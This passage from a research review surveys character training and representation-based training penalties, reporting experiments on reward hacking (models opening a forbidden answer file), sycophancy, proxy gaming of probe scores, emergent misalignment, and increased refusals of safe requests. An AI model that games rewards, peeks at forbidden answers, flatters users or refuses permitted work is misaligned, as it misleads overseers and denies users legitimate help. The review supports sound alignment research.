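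The copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. In ordinary conversation, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as the third copy did, and on one test the documents about bad AIs helped more. The researchers suggest that either set may have made alignment failures more salient, which could have helped the model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. But the documents were fictional scenarios and did not explain a constitution, so the result is weaker evidence against a full character-training pipeline.

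Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined more closely when documents lose their influence. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out work according to qualifications and past assignments. One set of documents promoted the charter and another promoted profit, each containing 190 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example assignments and tested them on cases where the two motives required different choices.

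| Documents promoted | Measured choice | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Maximizes profit | 92% | 46% |

When every example fitted both motives, the documents determined each model's preference. In this underspecified case, character training did what its supporters hope. But it took only 164 contrary examples to reverse each model's preference. Those examples are analogous to a slightly misspecified reward, although this stage used supervised examples and no reward.

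Comparing the two motives as explanations of the data helps show why so few examples are enough. Suppose a charter-following policy picks the cheapest crew in 10% of conflicting cases and a profit-seeking policy does so in 90%. Each example that favours the cheapest crew is then nine times as likely under the profit motive. Three such examples favour profit by 729 to 1, which outweighs starting odds of 99 to 1 for the charter. Thousands of ambiguous examples don't change the odds, because they are equally likely under both motives. Gradient descent doesn't weigh evidence this exactly, and the charter model still followed the charter in 13% of cases, but a few conflicting examples still outweigh thousands of ambiguous ones.

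The documents also had less effect under reinforcement learning, even when the reward was underspecified. Baines and colleagues used GRPO on assignments where both motives gave the same answer. In models that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 when the researchers used supervised examples. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. Finding the lowest price is also much easier than applying the charter, which may have given profit an unintended advantage.

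The crew experiment suggests that an early lead for the intended value is less dependable in real models than in the earlier calculation. Most conditions had only one training run, and the setting was simple and fictional, so the exact percentages matter less than how easily a small change in later training reversed the result.

Rewarding good traits directly may have a more lasting effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then tested them on unrelated questions. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model rewarded for good traits fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model harder to change, and the experiment didn't include a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge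 that they therefore can't isolate the effect of the traits.

### The proxies inside character training

The written constitution is a proxy for what its writers want, and a model can learn its words without acting on them. In the crew experiment, the charter-trained models with and without contrary examples knew the clauses and endorsed the charter at similar rates, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. A developer who checked the models' values by asking about them would have seen little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap between what their models said Claude believed and what the models said they themselves believed.

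Describing a rule to a model also has uneven effects on whether the model follows it. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, which otherwise followed the charter. Documents about those two clauses raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Much of the gain disappeared when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. This matters for proxy gaming because developers can't demonstrate every loophole in advance.

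Developers choose or rewrite the examples by a standard that is itself another proxy. For the advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude drafted each response, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution and then rewrote it. The misconduct rate was about 1% with the full procedure and 19% without the final rewrite. In an earlier attempt, using Anthropic's reward model to filter examples of resisting temptation worked less well than simply checking that the model had resisted. The researchers think the reward model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in those situations.

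Success therefore relied on a model that could already apply the constitution well enough to improve the examples. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because it behaved best on this data. Claude Opus 4 was more capable but more prone to misconduct, so a more capable model does not always write better training examples. Any blind spot in the model that writes the examples can also carry over into all of them.

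Reinforcement learning puts the most pressure on the judge because it optimizes the judge's score directly. In Khursheed and colleagues' pipeline, the models lied less on factual questions after training on the documents and examples, but returned close to their original rate of lying after training on the judge's score. Two of the three models also became somewhat more likely than the original models to take harmful actions in agentic tests. Neither result proves that the models exploited the judge, but following the constitution as the judge scored it did not reliably make them more honest or less harmful.

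A judge can also favour an easily produced sign of good character, such as refusing more often. After trait training, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% in Jagadeesh and colleagues' alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. The extra refusals didn't explain the overall improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

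They also trained a model on the same conversations, which called for good character, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the chosen traits. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. The benefit came from rewarding the traits, not from the conversations alone, so developers who shape character this way still need a grader that can recognize good character.

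## Shaping what a model represents and relies on

A grader of character sees only what a model writes, and some models in the crew experiment quoted their charter without following it. Developers can also read the activity inside a network and train on it. This is the most literal version of the shard-theory proposal because it acts on the considerations behind an output as well as the output itself. The fullest account comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the approach on image classifiers and on language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

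### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so the activations shift in that direction when the concept is present. If *z* is the list of activations and *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the dot product ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the concept is present.

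Researchers usually find a direction from examples with and without the concept. They can subtract one group's average activations from the other's (the difference of means), or fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into many separate features, gives candidate directions without labelled examples.

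A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one to constrain in training. Suppose one activation equals the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. The difference of means points along the first activation alone, because only that activation changes with the concept. If training keeps the model's output from changing along the probe's direction, the output can still be the sum of the two activations, which changes with the concept. Keeping the output from changing along the difference of means would prevent this.

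### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

*L*(θ) = *R*(θ) + λω(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights, *R* is the loss on the task (in reinforcement learning, the negative of the average reward), ω measures how badly the model violates a rule about a concept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The rule can limit either how much the model expresses the concept, in its outputs or activations, or how much it relies on the concept. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but shouldn't use it to score the applicant. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognizing harm, without expressing harm in its answer. In the earlier formula for shards, penalizing internal expression lowers *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), how active a consideration is, while penalizing reliance lowers *b*<sub>i</sub>(*a*),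 how much it influences the choice.

Fel and colleagues measure reliance by how fast the model's score for an output changes as the activations move along *v*. The penalty is the average square of that slope. One version, called gradient × input, multiplies the slope by ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ before squaring. The network can shrink this product by using the concept less or by representing less of it.

For expression, ω can be the average concept score of the model's outputs, ω = Σ π(*y*) *g*(*y*), where *g*(*y*) is a probe's reading of output *y*. If the probe reads the model's own activations, changing the weights changes both π and *g*. The same steps that gave the policy gradient now give two parts:

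∇ω = E[*g*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)] + E[∇*g*(*y*)].

The first part is an ordinary policy gradient with the concept score as a negative reward, so it changes which outputs the model produces. The second part changes the score a given output gets. If a hard-coded program gets a score of 2 for cheating, the first part makes that program less likely, while the second can lower its score to 0 without changing the program. Developers can drop the second part by treating the score as a fixed number or by scoring the output with a frozen copy of the model. That leaves only an added reward, so the dilemma about shaping rewards applies to it.

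### A two-feature example

A small regression shows what a reliance penalty can achieve. The model predicts a target from an intended feature *a* and an unwanted feature *b*. The target equals *b*, just as a flawed grader rewards whatever passes its tests. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model computes *w*<sub>a</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>b</sub>*b*, and training minimizes

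E[(*b* − *w*<sub>a</sub>*a* − *w*<sub>b</sub>*b*)²] + λ*w*<sub>b</sub>².

For any *w*<sub>b</sub>, the best weight on *a* is 0.8(1 − *w*<sub>b</sub>), which leaves an error of 0.36(1 − *w*<sub>b</sub>)². Minimizing that error plus the penalty gives

*w*<sub>b</sub> = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ).

A penalty of 0.36 halves the reliance on *b*, and a penalty of about 36 cuts it to a hundredth of its original size. The reliance never reaches zero, because a very small amount still improves the prediction and is barely penalized.

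If the model also has an exact copy of *b* that carries no penalty, all the weight moves to the copy, the error falls to zero, and raising λ has no further effect. By contrast, if *a* also predicted the target perfectly, even a tiny penalty would move all the weight to *a* with no loss of accuracy. Fel and colleagues prove this in general for linear models: if some optimal solution ignores the concept, then any positive λ selects only solutions that ignore it. An underspecified reward resembles this easy case. With a misspecified reward, the penalty and the reward push in opposite directions, so the network can do better by finding an unpenalized copy of the concept.

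The network can also build the copy during later training. Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network after removing the direction that encodes a concept. When training continues, the network immediately begins to rebuild the concept elsewhere, because its first layer still receives the concept and the task still rewards using it. In their simplified solution, applied to the features above, the model first relies more on *a* and then returns to *b*. When it relies on *a* most, it has already regained about 58% of its reliance on *b* and 94% of the performance it lost. Training to the end restores the rest.

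### Birds and backgrounds

In the cleanest experiment, the image classifier DINOv2 had to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The researchers then tested the classifier on 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and recorded its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background it did worst on.

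They found the background direction from 64 birds, each pictured on both backgrounds, recomputed it every 100 training steps, and penalized reliance on it at the network's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured reliance. In a version with most of the network frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Using the difference of means as the direction gave about 90%, compared with about 80% for an ordinary probe's direction.

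The same technique can handle conditional rules. The researchers trained a dog classifier to rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise. This is about as close as anyone has come to specifying what a model should attend to. But in the bird task, the bird alone was enough to get every label right, so these results cover only the easy case, where dropping the unwanted feature doesn't reduce accuracy.

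### Sycophancy that no example reveals

The sycophancy experiment is harder to dismiss. The open language model OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, it abandons correct answers more often when a user challenges them. Yet a judging model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the worse answers than in the better ones. The suspected cause is that a strong model wrote the better answers and a weak model wrote the worse ones. The strong model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the weak one, and OLMo seems to learn this difference even though no single example shows it.

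Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly, because there was so little to find in the data. Filtering, penalizing individual answers and inoculation prompting all did about as well as training with a lower learning rate, which also gives up some of the benefits of training. A gradient × input penalty on reliance kept sycophancy near its original level while preserving nearly all the improvement on benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several other reliance penalties failed on this task, though they had worked on the bird task.

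This is the paper's strongest result in favor of value shaping, because inspecting the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem. The penalized model still fitted the preference pairs well, so it apparently did not need sycophancy to fit them.

### A forbidden file

To study reward hacking, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on number puzzles similar to those in *Countdown-Code*. The prompt gave a range containing the target number and told the model not to open a file that contained the exact target. The model could succeed every time without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

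The researchers then took the highest concept score in each attempt, standardized it within its group of 32, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. Peeking nearly vanished within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96–98%. Using a random direction instead of the concept's had no effect. Discarding peeking attempts before each update worked in only one run out of three. The benefit carried over to a task the models had not trained on, chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model peeked in 30% of attempts at these puzzles, the ordinarily trained one in 99%, and the shaped ones in at most 0.4%.

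The size of the penalty helps explain this. Suppose a fraction *q* of the attempts in a group peek, and the score perfectly separates them from the rest. Standardizing makes the gap between the two kinds 1/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), so at full strength the penalty for peeking is 0.4/√(*q*(1 − *q*)). That is about 1.1 when 15% of attempts peek, and never less than 0.8. Successful attempts receive between 0.8 and 1.0, so the penalty easily outweighs any advantage of peeking over honest success. It would also outweigh the extra 0.4 that the coding agent receives for hard-coding.

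The internal score therefore corrected the reward by serving as a good detector. Once a model had learned that the target was always the lowest number, answering honestly earned as much reward as peeking. The experiment doesn't show that a shaped model would keep resisting a hack that still earned more reward after the penalty.

### A score that models learned to satisfy

In the last main experiment, the concept score replaced the task reward. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B stripped of its refusals to give less harmful answers. The only other training term kept their behaviour close to a reference model. On a standard set of harmful requests, training with a score computed on a frozen copy of the model cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. An earlier method, which trains directly through the probe, cut it to 0.16 and 0.19. Models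 trained with the frozen score also refused more safe requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10% for the earlier method.

Longer training led to proxy gaming of the value-shaping signal, much as the critics predicted. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still worked. But the models now responded to harmful requests with long moralizing passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of the safe requests and Llama 58%. Freezing the reader prevents training from changing how it reads a text, but the text can still drift towards whatever scores well. With only one run per setting, the exact point at which the gaming starts is uncertain.

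### What becomes of a penalized concept

Penalizing the direction that represents a concept can cause the model to represent that concept along a different direction. When Fel and colleagues kept penalizing the original background direction in the bird classifier, accuracy improved, but the background representation shifted to a direction the penalty didn't cover. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, the penalty followed the shift, and accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

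The penalty can also remove a concept from the layer. With gradient × input at the last layer, even a nonlinear probe could no longer find the background, because the network had reduced the penalty by no longer representing it. This loss is harmless in a bird classifier, but a language model that could no longer represent harm would have trouble refusing harmful requests.

The concept can also persist in a nonlinear form. A network might store the product of the concept and some other feature. If the other feature is positive as often as it is negative, the product averages zero whether or not the concept is present, so a linear probe finds nothing. Later layers can still recover the concept. When the researchers erased every linear trace of the background from a middle layer, linear probes at that layer fell close to chance, while a nonlinear probe remained almost perfect. Two layers later,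 linear probes could detect the background again.

The concept stayed readable in most of the experiments. The bird classifier's original detector still scored between 0.98 and 1.0 with penalties at a middle layer. The table gives the language models' scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Experiment | Original detector, before | Original detector, after | New linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
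| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking, no gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, score used as a reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | — |
| Harmfulness, gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The second part of the gradient caused most of the damage to the original detectors. After 400 updates with it, the detector for Mistral ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new probe usually restored detection, but fitting one takes labelled examples of the behaviour. Developers have those for hacks they know about, but not for a hack that a model learns in training and nobody has recognized.

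### Ablation, steering and feature-based rewards

Several older methods use concept directions differently, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show how they are related. When training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀, the best policy satisfies

log π\*(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β + a constant.

Suppose the reward contains an accidental bonus *u*(*y*) for some unwanted trait. Developers can subtract *u* from the reward, or they can use an inoculation prompt or a change to the activations to raise log π₀ by *u*/β during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. In theory these remedies are equivalent, and most of them worked in a test where 5% of the training data taught a trait such as overconfidence. The sycophancy experiment shows that their results can differ widely when the unwanted signal doesn't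 lie in individual examples.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which subtracts ⟨*z*, *v*⟩*v* from the activations on every training pass so that the model has to learn the task without the concept. In the two-feature example, the weight on *a* would rise to 0.8. The weight on *b* would get no gradient and keep its initial value. Ablation can therefore stop a model from learning to rely on a concept, but any reliance it already had comes back when the ablation ends.

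Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, identify two other drawbacks: someone has to label the concept first, and removing it can also remove information the task legitimately needs. The method can also be too weak. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ablated five directions at a middle layer to remove biases caused by narrow training data, but substantial bias remained in every model.

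Preventative steering, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2025, adds the unwanted concept during fine-tuning instead of removing it. The researchers collect a model's answers under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, then subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the "evil" answers to get a persona vector. They take the vector from whichever layer steers behaviour most strongly, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses a prompt instead of a vector.

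An independent comparison, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), found the method excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all, perhaps because a model steered towards bad behaviour produces too few good outputs to reinforce. This seriously limits its use against proxy gaming, which is mostly a problem in reinforcement learning.

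Feature-based rewards were designed for reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a frozen copy of Google's Gemma-3-12B to judge whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn a doubtful factual claim. The full system cut false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 35 came from the model making fewer errors after corrections were inserted into its text as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

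Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probes, though they accept that more optimization might change this. The probes cost about $3,800 to run for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model whose judgements they imitate. Gemini also graded the results. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a consistent mistake in Gemini's judgements could still have affected both the probes and the evaluation.

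### Who chooses the concept?

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew what the model was doing wrong. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues had a language model identify the misleading cues instead. Every training image of a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which is a sign of treatment, not of the disease. Claude Opus 5.5 rated how likely each of 120 features from a sparse autoencoder was to be a misleading cue, without seeing any labels for drains. In one version, its instructions didn't mention drains either. It picked out tubes, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Penalizing reliance on these features raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the accuracy achieved by training on balanced data.

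Bhalla and colleagues use statistical tests to find the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and a person then decides which differences the model should learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use no labels. They fine-tune a model once, find the direction in which its weights changed most, discard the model, and train again while blocking change along that direction. This removed all the misalignment they measured in a model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance. The method assumes that the unwanted pattern is consistent across examples and changes the weights more than the task does. Someone still has to judge whether the pattern is unwanted.

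Checking the direction is just as difficult. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained image probes without any examples of the concept they were meant to detect, and these probes were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. A probe for cars responded to vegetation and road. A probe for cheating could likewise respond to difficult tasks, or to the way programmers write about tests, and still look accurate.

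Steering is a stricter test because it shows whether changing the direction changes the behaviour, though a direction that passes may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for features that made a normal model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model better when weakened. They then penalized growth in the best 20 of these features during fine-tuning on bad advice and similar data. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, while penalizing random features did not protect the model in this way. The misalignment returned with longer training, and a new search found other features in the same layer that could produce it.

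A direction that works in one model may also fail in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, though removing its own direction had helped. This suggests that developers need examples from the model and training data they are using, so they would have to find proxy-gaming hacks before they could block them. The forbidden-file experiment is more encouraging, because one of the directions that suppressed peeking came from invented examples of cheating on ordinary software tasks, none of them about number puzzles.
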